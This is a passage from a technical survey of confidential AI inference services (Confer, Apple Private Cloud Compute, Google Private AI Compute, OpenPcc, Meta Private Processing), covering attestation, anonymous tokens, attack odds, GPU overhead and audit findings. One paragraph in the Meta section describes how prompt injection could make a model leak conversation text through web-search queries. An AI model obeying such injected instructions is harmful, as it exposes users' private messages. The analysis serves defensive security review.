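An operator who alters the page can make it skip the checks and send the prompt to an ordinary server, without forging a report or adding an entry to the log. The altered page can also get *s* from the passkey and upload it, which exposes the whole stored history. The passkey's protection against phishing doesn't help, because the altered page comes from the right domain. The operator can send this page to one user, once, and the normal page to everybody else. This makes the page a much easier target than the TEE for an operator under a court order, or for an intruder who controls the web server.

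Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes Marlinspike as writing that nobody but the user, "not even me", has access to conversations on Confer. The design supports this claim as long as the browser receives the genuine page, which a user cannot easily check.

Lumo's web version has the same weakness. In the October 2025 Cloudflare post *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, Rosenberg lists confidential language models among the services that depend on a website's JavaScript for the last step of their checks. He contrasts websites with phone apps, where app stores ensure that nobody tampers with an app during delivery, that all users get the same one, and that the record of its versions is public.

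Rosenberg and others are trying to bring these properties to the web with a system called WAICT (Web Application Integrity, Consistency, and Transparency). A participating site publishes a manifest listing the hashes of its scripts and other files. Each new manifest *mₙ* goes into a log in which every entry depends on the one before: *hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *mₙ*). Altering an old manifest would change every later hash. Independent witnesses sign the log's current state only after checking that the site has added entries without changing old ones. The browser verifies the signatures and refuses scripts that are missing from the manifest. It also carries a list of participating sites, so an intruder can't just switch the protection off.

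This would do for Confer's page roughly what the transparency log does for its virtual machine, with the same limit. Rosenberg acknowledges that transparency only lets outsiders audit the code, and doesn't detect malicious code or prevent a site from distributing it. To gain some time, the proposal makes browsers wait, for example 24 hours, before accepting that a site has left the system. In May 2026 Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* announced an early prototype in Firefox Nightly, the browser's test version. Users have to switch it on themselves, and Mozilla calls it a work in progress.

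A native app is the more practical remedy for now. Confer (2026) is available in Apple's App Store for iPhones with iOS 26 and for Macs with macOS 26 and Apple chips. Those users don't receive new code at every visit, but they must trust Apple to deliver the same app to everyone and trust what Confer put into it. The Privacy Guides developer named two open-source projects, the virtual machine image and the proxy, but not the client. Freedom of the Press Foundation tells journalists in *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* that people "with the know-how" can check the server's code, but that check helps users only if their client performs it correctly.

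### Recorded traffic and quantum computers

An adversary can also record Confer's encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later if a large quantum computer is built. Such a computer could calculate the private key *a* from the public key *aG*, then derive the session keys. Forward secrecy doesn't prevent this, because the attacker could recompute the deleted key from the recording. The threat already matters because lithium prescriptions and legal troubles may still be sensitive in fifteen years.

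Post-quantum key exchange replaces or supplements Diffie–Hellman with a method based on a problem that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The usual choice is ML-KEM, which the United States standardised in 2024. Most services combine it with elliptic-curve key exchange, so an attacker has to break both. Signal introduced post-quantum key exchange in 2023 and Apple's iMessage in 2024. Current versions of Chrome and Firefox also use it in TLS with any website whose server supports it. An ordinary chatbot can therefore have post-quantum encryption between the user and its front end, where the operator can still read the prompt.

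Confer sends prompts through a Noise channel inside a TLS connection. If the TLS connection uses ML-KEM, it protects prompts from somebody who taps a Wi-Fi network or an internet cable. The Noise channel has to protect them from Confer, its hosting company and anyone who records traffic behind the front end. Standard Noise Pipes relies on elliptic curves alone, so unless Confer adds ML-KEM to that handshake, those parties could record prompts now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. The same is true of Lumo's inner layer if its model server uses a conventional PGP key.

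Confer derives the keys for stored chats from *s* with hashes, and the known quantum attacks on hashes and symmetric ciphers are far too weak to search 2²⁵⁶ values. Lumo's chain of storage keys includes the user's PGP key pair, which a quantum computer could break if the pair uses a conventional algorithm. Protecting attestation from quantum attacks is less urgent, because somebody who learns to forge a chip's signature in 2040 can deceive users from then on but cannot change where a prompt went in 2026.

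Progress in mathematics could break encryption without a quantum computer. Tyler Cowen asked about this in Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)*, recorded in October 2026 after a run of mathematical results by AI. Marlinspike said he didn't know. He took some comfort in the number of people who have worked on cryptography's hard problems, and he expected a second change of algorithms to take less than the five years he attributed to the post-quantum switch. A quick change would protect new chats, but not traffic that someone had already recorded.

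### Accounts, models and price

Confer hides what users write much better than it hides who they are, because it can see from their accounts who is chatting and when. Early users could sign in only with a Google account, which several found odd for a privacy service. Confer then added email registration. According to Galaxus, Confer aims to protect the content of conversations, not to offer complete anonymity. One participant in the Privacy Guides thread *Confer* saw no need for an email address when passkeys already identify a returning user. Another guessed that Confer wanted to prevent abuse of its free tier.

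In early 2026, Confer's free tier allowed 20 messages a day and five active chats with a basic model. Unlimited use and more advanced models cost $34.99 a month. Confer did not name these models, which annoyed some prospective subscribers. Users can't judge a model's quality in advance without knowing which one it is. According to heise online's *Confer*, they were presumably open-weight models such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. This is plausible, since Confer can run those without asking another company for its weights.

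Some people care more about the model than the encryption. One Hacker News commenter thought ChatGPT already knew more about them than Google once had, but still called accepting inferior models for the sake of privacy a hard tradeoff. Constantin reports that Marlinspike told Cowen the large AI companies could build private services themselves. In March 2026, Marlinspike announced that he would work on integrating Confer's technology into Meta AI, to combine it with the advanced models Meta was building.

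## Apple Private Cloud Compute, Google Private AI Compute and OpenPcc

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's server system for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple announced it in June 2024, eighteen months before Confer launched, as the cloud part of Apple Intelligence. Like Confer, PCC encrypts each prompt to a machine that has first proved what software it runs. It is also designed to hide the sender from Apple and to stop an attacker who controls a few machines from choosing whose prompts reach them. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute. OpenPcc, a research prototype from June 2026, is an attempt to rebuild the idea on hardware that anyone can buy.

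Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the 2024 design, acknowledges that "complete end-to-end encryption is not an option" because the model has to read the request. Apple claims end-to-end encryption only between the user's device and the servers the device has checked.

### The five requirements of the 2024 design

Apple calls PCC's servers nodes. The original nodes contain Apple's own chips and run a stripped-down operating system derived from iOS and macOS. The attestation covers all the code on the server, whereas Confer's covers one virtual machine. Apple set five requirements for the system.

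Stateless computation means that a node uses a prompt only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. The inference software deletes each request when it finishes, and the node regularly discards the memory in which it handled user data. At every restart, a security processor, the Secure Enclave, also makes new random keys for the node's data disk and doesn't save the old ones, so anything a bug left on the disk becomes unreadable. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) reports that the system's answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is only weak evidence of statelessness, since a server could log prompts without using them in later answers.

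Enforceable guarantees have to come from the node's own technology, without trusting staff or other machines in the data centre. The main mechanism is code signing. The node runs only programs on an approved list, which the Secure Enclave loads and nobody can extend while the node is running. The Secure Enclave also prevents the decryption keys from leaving the machine. The load balancers that distribute requests among the nodes have no decryption keys.

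The third requirement, no privileged runtime access, means Apple's engineers have no special way into a running node, even during an outage. The nodes have no remote shells, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics whose fields Apple has specified in advance can leave a node.

Non-targetability means that an attacker can't single out one user's requests without attacking the system broadly. Apple's mechanism is "target diffusion", which makes requests anonymous and encrypts them to a limited set of nodes. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called non-targetability an interesting idea that nobody had previously applied to machine learning.

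Verifiable transparency means outside researchers can check these promises and confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use. Apple publishes its compiled programs and, as Confer does, records their measurements in a transparency log that users' devices check.

### A token that Apple signs without seeing

Apple doesn't charge for PCC, so it needs to keep out people who have no eligible device. An ordinary login would do this but would also link every prompt to a user. PCC instead uses anonymous credentials, tokens that prove a user is entitled to a service without revealing who the user is. They depend on blind signatures, which let a service sign a number without seeing it.

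Suppose the signing service publishes the numbers *n* = 55 and *e* = 3 and keeps *d* = 27 secret. (A real *n* has hundreds of digits.) It signs a number by raising it to the power *d* and taking the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* and taking the remainder again, which gives back the original number.

1. The device picks a random token, 8, and a random blinding factor, 2.
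2. It computes 8 × 2³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9. It sends the 9 to the service, with proof that it is an eligible device.
3. The service signs the 9. The remainder of 9²⁷ is 4, so it returns 4.
4. The device divides 4 by its blinding factor and gets 2.
5. Later, the device presents the token 8 with the signature 2. Since 2³ = 8, the signature is valid.

This works because (*m* · *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ · *r* (mod *n*), where *m* is the token and *r* the blinding factor. The service signed a 9 and later received an 8, but it can't connect the two because practically any other token could also have produced the 9 with a different blinding factor.

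### The path of an anonymous request

Dittmar and colleagues reconstructed the protocol by taking apart Apple's client software, as did Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*. PCC uses blind signatures twice:

1. The device identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service and receives a blind-signed Token Granting Token. This token belongs to one user on one device and lasts for at least several days.
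2. The device shows the Token Granting Token to a second Apple service and receives a batch of One-Time Tokens, also blind-signed. Apple limits each user's consumption at this point. Zhou and colleagues found that a device tries to keep about 50 One-Time Tokens in stock.
3. When the user makes a request, the device gets a list of available nodes from the load balancer and checks their attestations.
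4. The device encrypts the prompt and the Token Granting Token so that only those nodes can decrypt them. It attaches a One-Time Token to the outside of the package.
5. Apple's gateway checks the One-Time Token and passes the package to a node, which decrypts the prompt and answers it.

From the second step on, all of this traffic passes through an oblivious relay, a third-party server that forwards encrypted requests and hides the user's network address from the operator. Cloudflare and Fastly run the relays for Apple. The system therefore divides the information about a request among several parties:

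| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | The account and device | The prompts |
| Relay | The network address, and the time and size of each request | The prompt |
| Gateway and load balancer | The One-Time Token and which model the request needs | The address, account and prompt |
| Node | The prompt and the Token Granting Token | The address and account |

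The division fails if the parties share what they know. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on these systems, points out that the relay companies and Apple could together identify a user and route that person's requests to a compromised node. An operator could also try to identify senders without the relay's help by giving each user a different encryption key. Apple guards against this by publishing its keys in the transparency log.

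The tokens are less anonymous than one would expect from the mathematics. Dittmar and colleagues found that each One-Time Token contains a hash of the Token Granting Token and a random value called a salt. A node receives both tokens and the salt, so it can tell when two One-Time Tokens belong to the same device. The Token Granting Token alone would be enough to group the requests, because a device sends the same one each time. A compromised node could therefore link the prompts it received from one device over several days, though it would not have the owner's name.

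According to the essay, Apple also passes eight bits of unspecified fraud-detection data when it issues tokens. Eight bits have 256 possible values, so they could at most divide 100 million users into groups averaging about 390,000 people. That is far too coarse to identify anyone by itself, but it could help narrow a search when combined with other clues.

Other flaws mainly weaken Apple's defence against freeloaders. Dittmar and colleagues could use the same One-Time Token two to five times, and found that the servers skipped a check described in Apple's documentation. Apple clarified the documentation but didn't change the protocol. Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker could steal tokens from one Mac and use its owner's allowance on another. This doesn't expose the owner's prompts, but the relay hides the thief's address, as it does every user's. Apple moved the tokens to a better-protected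 store in macOS 26.2, which makes theft harder but is not a complete fix, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device*.

### The odds of reaching a compromised node

The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe Apple's actual fleet. Suppose PCC has *N* = 10,000 nodes and an attacker has broken into *c* of them, perhaps by tampering with the hardware. Each device encrypts its request for *k* = 20 nodes chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the attacker's nodes can decrypt a given request is

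1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *c*/*N*)ᵏ

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* nodes from *N*. Only one of the 20 nodes normally receives the request and answers it, so the chance that this node belongs to the attacker is just *c*/*N*.

| Compromised nodes | One of them answers the request | At least one of them could decrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
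| 10 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 88% |

The last column matters if the attacker can also copy encrypted requests inside the data centre and take them to a compromised node. If devices encrypted each request for all 10,000 nodes, one compromised node could decrypt every request the attacker copied.

Suppose the attacker has ten nodes and wants to read one journalist's prompts. An attacker who also controls the load balancer can choose which nodes each device is offered, but can't tell which device is the journalist's. To be sure of reading her prompts, the attacker has to include a compromised node in every list. Compromised nodes would then appear in all of the lists instead of 2% of them. Apple says the selection is "statistically auditable", so somebody should notice a bias this large.

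To steer only the journalist's requests, the attacker needs to control the relay too, because only the relay has access to the network address a request came from. With control of both, the attacker could give bad lists to her alone, which would hardly affect the overall statistics. A government that wanted Apple to do this would also need the cooperation of Cloudflare or Fastly.

Non-targetability protects much less against an attacker who doesn't care whose prompts they read. If a user sends 1,000 requests, there is a 63% chance that one of the ten compromised nodes answers at least one of them. If all users together send 100 million requests a day, the attacker can read about 100,000 of them. These come from random users and have no names attached, but a prompt may contain its author's name. The real odds would differ somewhat from these because Apple's load balancer prefers nodes that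 are likely to be free.

### What researchers can inspect

In 2024, Apple promised to publish the software of every production release of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for inspection, along with the source code of some security-critical parts. That October, it released a Virtual Research Environment that lets researchers start a PCC release on their own Mac, modify it, debug it and check the transparency log (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024).

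Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reported that this access had led to the discovery of a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC node when it starts. A researcher found the flaw in the Virtual Research Environment and showed that an attacker could use it to write files with full administrative rights and redirect the node's telemetry to an outside server. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. Attestation would not have revealed the flaw to users, because the flaw was part of the published software.

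PCC does not have reproducible builds, so researchers have to study the compiled programs directly. In principle this is a better test than reading the source code, since the compiled program is what handles the prompts, but it is slow. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple removed the function names that would help researchers navigate the program. A small backdoor is much easier to miss in such a program than in source code.

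Apple's 2024 terms also allow up to 90 days between entering a release in the log and publishing its software. User devices can trust the release as soon as it is in the log, so it could process prompts for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

Software inspection also cannot show whether somebody has tampered with the chips. Apple takes high-resolution images of each node's components during manufacture, seals the server with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks in the data centre. Ernst & Young's *Independent Service Auditor's Assurance Report* (2026) covers Apple's controls over the system that prepares nodes for service, from May 2025 to April 2026. These precautions are sensible, but users cannot repeat them.

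*OpenPcc* (2026), the paper on the research prototype, objects that Apple designs and certifies the chips, writes the operating system and runs the service. If Apple is the adversary, its attestation proves little, because Apple could certify a machine that misreports what software it runs. Confer's users at least rely on a chip maker that doesn't run the chatbot.

### PCC on Google's servers

PCC no longer runs only on Apple's hardware. In June 2026, Apple introduced a new Siri and a new generation of models developed with technology from Google's Gemini. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes five models in three privacy tiers. The smaller models run on the user's device. Nodes with Apple chips still handle many cloud requests, but the most demanding work, including complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software, goes to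 Google Cloud. *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, confirmed that the largest model, Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA GPUs there.

The new Siri could also expose more about the user than earlier features could. According to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life*, it can draw on an index of the user's content, whatever is on the screen, and tools that act inside apps. Before this, PCC mostly handled small writing tasks. When Dittmar and colleagues tested macOS 15.4, summaries, lists, tables and suggested email replies went to PCC, while proofreading, rewriting and image generation stayed on the Mac. The system chose between them without telling the user and had no setting for keeping everything on the device.

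A developer's question in Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) indicates that other companies' apps can now send data to PCC. The same programming interface lets an app use outside models, such as Anthropic's or Google's, so users can't assume that PCC processes their text just because an app works with Apple Intelligence.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements but changes how the system meets them. The nodes in Google Cloud use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in their confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only releases it has approved. Apple also counts the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base, and applies the same rules on inspection and administrative access to them, rather than relying on the confidential virtual machine alone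 to keep out the host.

Google now owns the data centre and the machines, which makes it a new physical adversary in the threat model. Apple responds with an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet, so that nobody can secretly add a server. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker with stolen Intel keys would still have to defeat the second vendor's check. This partly answers the objection in *OpenPcc*, since Apple no longer vouches for all the hardware itself. However, Google makes the Titan chip, so where Titan provides one of the two checks, Google is vouching for its own machines.

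Apple said it would phase in the full set of these protections for PCC on Google Cloud during the summer preview, so the earliest users of the new Siri had less protection than the full design provides. It also promised to publish the binaries and give researchers access to live nodes in a special research mode.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute has a similar structure. It combines AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines with Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Based on Google's public documents, *OpenPcc* credits the service with encryption up to the inference machine, deletion of user data, anonymity and remote attestation.

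The main criticism, made in *OpenPcc*, is that outsiders can't easily verify Google's claims because the company publishes neither the source code nor the compiled programs. A user's device can still check the software's measurement, but nobody outside Google can find out what that software does. Parts of Apple's system are unreadable too, but researchers can reverse-engineer its programs and have found flaws that way.

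Google hired the security firm NCC Group to audit the system and released a summary of the report. An audit can find serious mistakes, and the auditors may see code that Google would never publish. But it covers only the version the auditors examined, and outsiders can't check whether a later release matches it. The essay on private AI clouds considers Apple's system the furthest along and Google's "very early on", though it notes Google's long experience with confidential computing.

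*OpenPcc* is inconsistent about who vouches for Google's hardware. It states in the text that Google, like Apple, controls the root of trust, but in its comparison table it gives Google full marks for separating the root of trust from the service operator. Both are partly right, because AMD signs the attestation for the main processors, while Google designs and certifies the TPUs that run the model.

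Little is public about how Google protects data inside those TPUs. In November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced new versions of the chip. The 8tx is for confidential inference and works with AMD host processors. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* calls it Google's first confidential TPU, which leaves unclear how the TPUs in Private AI Compute had protected prompts for the previous year. The 8tx would be an obvious fit for the service.

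Google is also moving away from stateless processing. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory layer. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes it as a way for assistants to keep their context when a user switches devices. Because this memory has to outlast the request, its privacy depends on who can use the keys to the stored data, as it does with the chat histories of Lumo and Confer.

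### OpenPcc on ordinary hardware

OpenPcc tries to remove the dependence on one company's chips and unpublished code. It assumes that the service's administrators and the cloud provider are hostile and fully control the host machines, including the hypervisor. It excludes side channels, denial of service and prompt-based attacks on the model, and leaves chip makers to prevent leaks from inside the protected hardware.

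The prototype has three parts. An inference node runs the model in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode, and erases the prompt and the model's working memory of it before sending the answer. A gateway forwards encrypted requests but has no keys to decrypt them. The client on the user's device checks the node before sending anything, much as Confer's page does, but Intel's verification service first combines the evidence from the processor and the GPU into one signed statement.

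Intel and NVIDIA thus vouch for machines that somebody else operates, and any company can buy the same equipment.

The paper reports OpenPcc's performance overhead with Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model, across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The comparison system had the same gateway and server but no confidential hardware or attestation. OpenPcc's median delay before the first token was 6.73% longer, and its median generation speed was 3.78% lower. The delay increased most, by 28.9%, for a single short prompt. With long prompts and many simultaneous requests, the increase was often below 1% because the GPU's work took up nearly all the time.

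Attestation takes about two seconds, but the client can reuse the result for several minutes. When 100 requests share one attestation, it adds an average of about 22 milliseconds to each.

These figures probably understate the overhead of a full service. The client, gateway and node all ran on one physical computer, so the prompts never crossed the internet, and there was no relay. The comparison system was also already slow. In the heaviest test, the model generated 63 tokens per second for each user when it ran directly, but only 26 with the gateway and its message format added. The paper rightly doesn't attribute this slowdown to encryption, but anyone who deployed the prototype unchanged would still experience it.

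The prototype is also far from complete. The paper's comparison table gives OpenPcc full marks on all seven criteria, including anonymity and reproducible builds, but according to the future work section, the relay, the reproducible system image and the transparency log do not exist yet. The paper's list of client checks includes the virtual machine's firmware but not the operating system or the inference program, both of which Confer's measurement covers. The client also accepts processors that Intel reports as out of date, which may lack recent security fixes.

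Without the relay, OpenPcc also doesn't yet have non-targetability. The gateway sees each user's network address and chooses the node. Attestation stops it from sending a journalist's prompts to a machine with the wrong measurement, but not to a genuine machine whose memory an attacker has learned to read. In the example with ten compromised nodes, the gateway could send all her prompts to those nodes and route everyone else's normally.

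## Meta's Private Processing and Incognito Chat

Private Processing is Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages without letting Meta read them. Meta announced it in April 2025 for summaries of unread messages and for writing suggestions. In May 2026 the company extended it to Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to its assistant, Meta AI. The design has the same main parts as Apple's Private Cloud Compute: attested TEEs, an oblivious relay, anonymous credentials and a log of released software.

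WhatsApp is a harder case than chatbots like Lumo and Confer, though, whose users mostly send their own questions. Someone who requests a summary of a WhatsApp chat also sends what other people wrote, and WhatsApp had promised those people that only the participants could read it.

### From the phone to the GPU and back

Suppose someone returns to 60 unread messages in a family group and taps the button for a summary. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that the company last revised in October 2026, describes the path roughly like this:

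1. The app identifies itself to Meta's credential service and collects anonymous tokens. It gets the public key of Meta's gateway from an outside company, Fastly.
2. The app encrypts its opening message with that key and sends it through an oblivious relay, also run by Fastly.
3. The gateway removes this outer layer of encryption, checks a token and picks a confidential virtual machine by region and load. It doesn't know whose request it is handling.
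4. The virtual machine generates a new key pair and returns an attestation report, which includes a random number from the app's opening message.
5. The app checks the report, including the firmware version and the random number. It also checks that Cloudflare, which keeps the log of released software, has signed the measurement recently enough.
6. The app sends the 60 messages over a TLS connection that ends inside the virtual machine. A program there, the Orchestrator, checks the attestation of a second virtual machine, which has a GPU, and forwards the messages to the language model on it.
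7. The summary returns to the phone in encrypted form, either through the relay or through WhatsApp's ordinary chat servers.

The security firm NCC Group audited the summaries before their launch. According to its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025), the app at the time sent a random ID, the phone's country setting and the messages in order, each with its text and the sender's display name. Photos stayed on the phone, but the Android app sent their captions. The eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 generated the summary, and a second model, in its own TEE, checked whether it complied with Meta's standards. Meta has since widened the scope, and the 2026 white paper also covers calls and media.

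The virtual machines have no database, and the inference software discards its working memory of a prompt when the request ends. The app therefore resends the chat's earlier turns with every new message, as Lumo's and Confer's apps do.

### What Meta still learns

| What Meta can see | Why |
|---|---|
| That an account uses these features | The app identifies itself when it collects tokens |
| The user's network address, for some features | The app may connect directly once the gateway has picked a machine |
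| When an answer arrives and roughly how long it is | Some answers pass through WhatsApp's chat servers |
| Web searches, as readable text | The model sends them to Meta's servers, which pass them to a search engine |
| Approved log lines, error reports and load figures | The virtual machines export them |

Direct connections are convenient but weaken anonymity. WhatsApp normally sees the same network address when the user's phone connects to send messages, so Meta could often work out which account a request belongs to. To stop an insider from steering that user to a compromised machine, Meta instead chooses machines at random from a pool of a minimum size and strictly limits retries.

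The limit on retries greatly reduces an attacker's chance of getting a request to a compromised machine. In the earlier example with 10 compromised machines out of 10,000, an attacker who could break the connection and make the phone try again 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of success. With five attempts, the chance is 0.5%.

Web search is the largest gap in the table. If a user asks whether a manufacturer has recalled a batch of lithium tablets, the model may need to search for current information, and it sends the search query out of the TEE unencrypted. Meta says it doesn't associate queries with the user's identity, but a query may name a small clinic or a relative. The system allows at most five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters. Users can see each query and turn web search off.

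Meta's white paper is inconsistent about whether prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the model reads) can expose data to outsiders. Its threat model assumes that it can't, because the features share data with nobody else. But the section on web search describes the limit on queries as a defence against prompt injection. The second account is more convincing, since five queries can carry up to 500 characters of a conversation out of the TEE.

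The logs are less worrying because a filter lets out only messages that match approved patterns. The filter is part of the measured software, so Meta can't secretly loosen it. The machines log freely while they start up, but they don't yet have the keys to receive user data.

### How a confidential GPU works

AMD's technology protects the virtual machine's memory, but a GPU is a separate device. On an ordinary server, the host can read whatever the processor sends to it. NVIDIA's H100, which Meta uses, was the first GPU with a confidential mode that extends the protected area to the GPU:

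1. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and measures it. It also locks debugging ports and performance counters that a hostile host could use to spy on the computation.
2. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on session keys with the GPU.
3. The virtual machine obtains a signed attestation report from the GPU and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. If they don't match, Meta's virtual machine shuts down.
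4. To send a prompt, the driver encrypts it and places the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of memory outside the protected area. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it internally. Results come back the same way.

Inside the GPU, the model works on readable text, so the arithmetic runs at its normal speed.

The user's phone checks only the first virtual machine. Software on that machine checks the second virtual machine, whose software checks the GPU. A mistake anywhere in this chain could send messages to an unprotected chip even if the phone's own checks succeed.

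The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs that share a model. An attacker would need physical access to exploit either gap. Meta argues that the memory sits inside the chip's package and that nobody sells equipment to tap NVLink at its speed. The auditors at NCC Group were not very concerned either, partly because each model they examined fitted on one GPU, though larger models may not. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink, and Meta says it is still evaluating such hardware.

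### What the protection costs

Most of the overhead comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. To produce a token, the processor launches many small programs, called kernels, on the GPU. In confidential mode, every launch passes through the encrypted channel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 15.7 microseconds per launch on a B200 GPU in confidential mode and 3.45 microseconds without it.

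A simulated step of text generation with about 181 launches took 2.6 milliseconds on the ordinary system and 6.4 on the confidential one, a 2.4-fold slowdown. Recording the launches in advance and submitting them as a single job reduced the times to 2.5 and 2.6 milliseconds, respectively. The encryption hardware was the same in both tests, so most of the slowdown was avoidable.

This helps explain why published figures vary so much. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* presents TEEChat, a research prototype with an H100 and an AMD processor. The machine-learning library PyTorch ran 1.87 times slower in the TEE without adjustments. After optimisation, TEEChat added about 1% to response times for models with more than 30 billion parameters.

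*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) describes what appears to be the same prototype under the name Minions Secure. Averaged over different loads, confidential mode reduced queries per second by 22% with a three-billion-parameter model but only 0.3% with a 32-billion-parameter one. A larger model does more arithmetic per GPU kernel launch, so the fixed overhead of each launch matters less. Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat, which users would notice more than the reduced throughput.

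*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that a TEE reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 4% to 8% for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters on an H100. The loss shrank with longer prompts and more simultaneous requests. Biderman and colleagues found that it grew with 32 or more simultaneous requests, so the effect of heavy load probably depends on the software. Chrapek and colleagues also ran the model on Intel processors without a GPU, where the TEE reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased the delay per token by up to 20%. For small loads, this was cheaper than renting a confidential GPU, and the Intel processors encrypt their memory, unlike the H100.

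*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The confidential server produced 1,239 tokens per second instead of 1,459 with Mistral-7B, a loss of 15%, and 820 instead of 994 with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, a loss of 17%. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the gap by the slower speed. The wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28%, respectively.

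The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, may have lost more because it uses only about three billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It probably does a similar amount of arithmetic per launch to the small model that did badly in the Stanford test. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the causes, so this explanation is a guess.

At the other end, Asad and Grunseid served a model with 229 billion parameters and lost about 1.5% of its speed on four B200 GPUs and 3% on eight, where more encrypted data crossed NVLink. Standard software without their adjustments lost 30% to 40%. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they report their method and the bad results in detail. A carefully tuned service with large models should lose a few percent, and a small one on a single H100 perhaps 5% to 20%. Speed is therefore a weak reason to leave prompts on unprotected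 GPUs, as Proton does.

### Two audits and what they found

Before launch, Meta hired two security firms to examine the system, both of which could read its source code. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review during the first half of 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants from Trail of Bits spent a total of twelve person-weeks on theirs in February 2025.

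| | Bakos Lang and colleagues | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High severity | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 14 | 4 |
| Informational | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | **21** | **28** |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 0 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 5 | 8 |

heise online's *Writing Help* adds these up to 49 vulnerabilities, but some are the same flaw found twice. The firms also graded differently. Both noticed that the app didn't properly verify the version of AMD's firmware, so an attacker could pass off an old version with known holes as a new one. Trail of Bits rated this high and NCC Group rated it low. The totals are a poor guide to how dangerous the system was, and the individual flaws are more informative.

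One of them concerned a configuration file that the virtual machine read after the hardware had measured the machine. According to Trail of Bits, an insider at Meta could have added a line to this file that made the machine load an extra program. The program could have copied every message to another server, and users' phones would still have received the approved measurement. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of harmless settings.

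Another flaw was that the measurement didn't cover the tables in which the host describes the available hardware to the virtual machine. A malicious host could invent a device, declare that it needed access to the machine's private memory, and use the device to read messages or keys. Meta replaced the startup program with one that compares the tables with a measured hash.

The attestation reports also lacked the random number in step 4 of the request path. An attacker who stole one machine's keys once could have replayed its old report from a server anywhere, and phones would have kept sending messages to that server. With the random number, a report is valid only for the connection that requested it.

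The audits led to changes in two more steps of the request path. The virtual machines did not verify the GPU's attestation until Trail of Bits objected. Phones used to get the gateway's public key from Meta, which could have given a particular user a different key and used it to recognise that user's requests at the gateway.

All five flaws found in the audits would have helped a malicious insider, and exploiting them did not require breaking AMD's or NVIDIA's encryption. Meta fixed them before launch.

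### What remains unfixed

In its report, Trail of Bits listed two high-severity findings as only partly resolved. It later wrote that Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, which slightly overstates the fixes.

An attestation proves that a chip is genuine, but not that it is in Meta's data centre. Meta now publishes an identifier for each approved chip in Cloudflare's log, which would help outsiders spot a chip with stolen keys. However, Meta enrols a chip by trusting it the first time it appears, so nobody can tell from the log whether someone had tampered with it before then.

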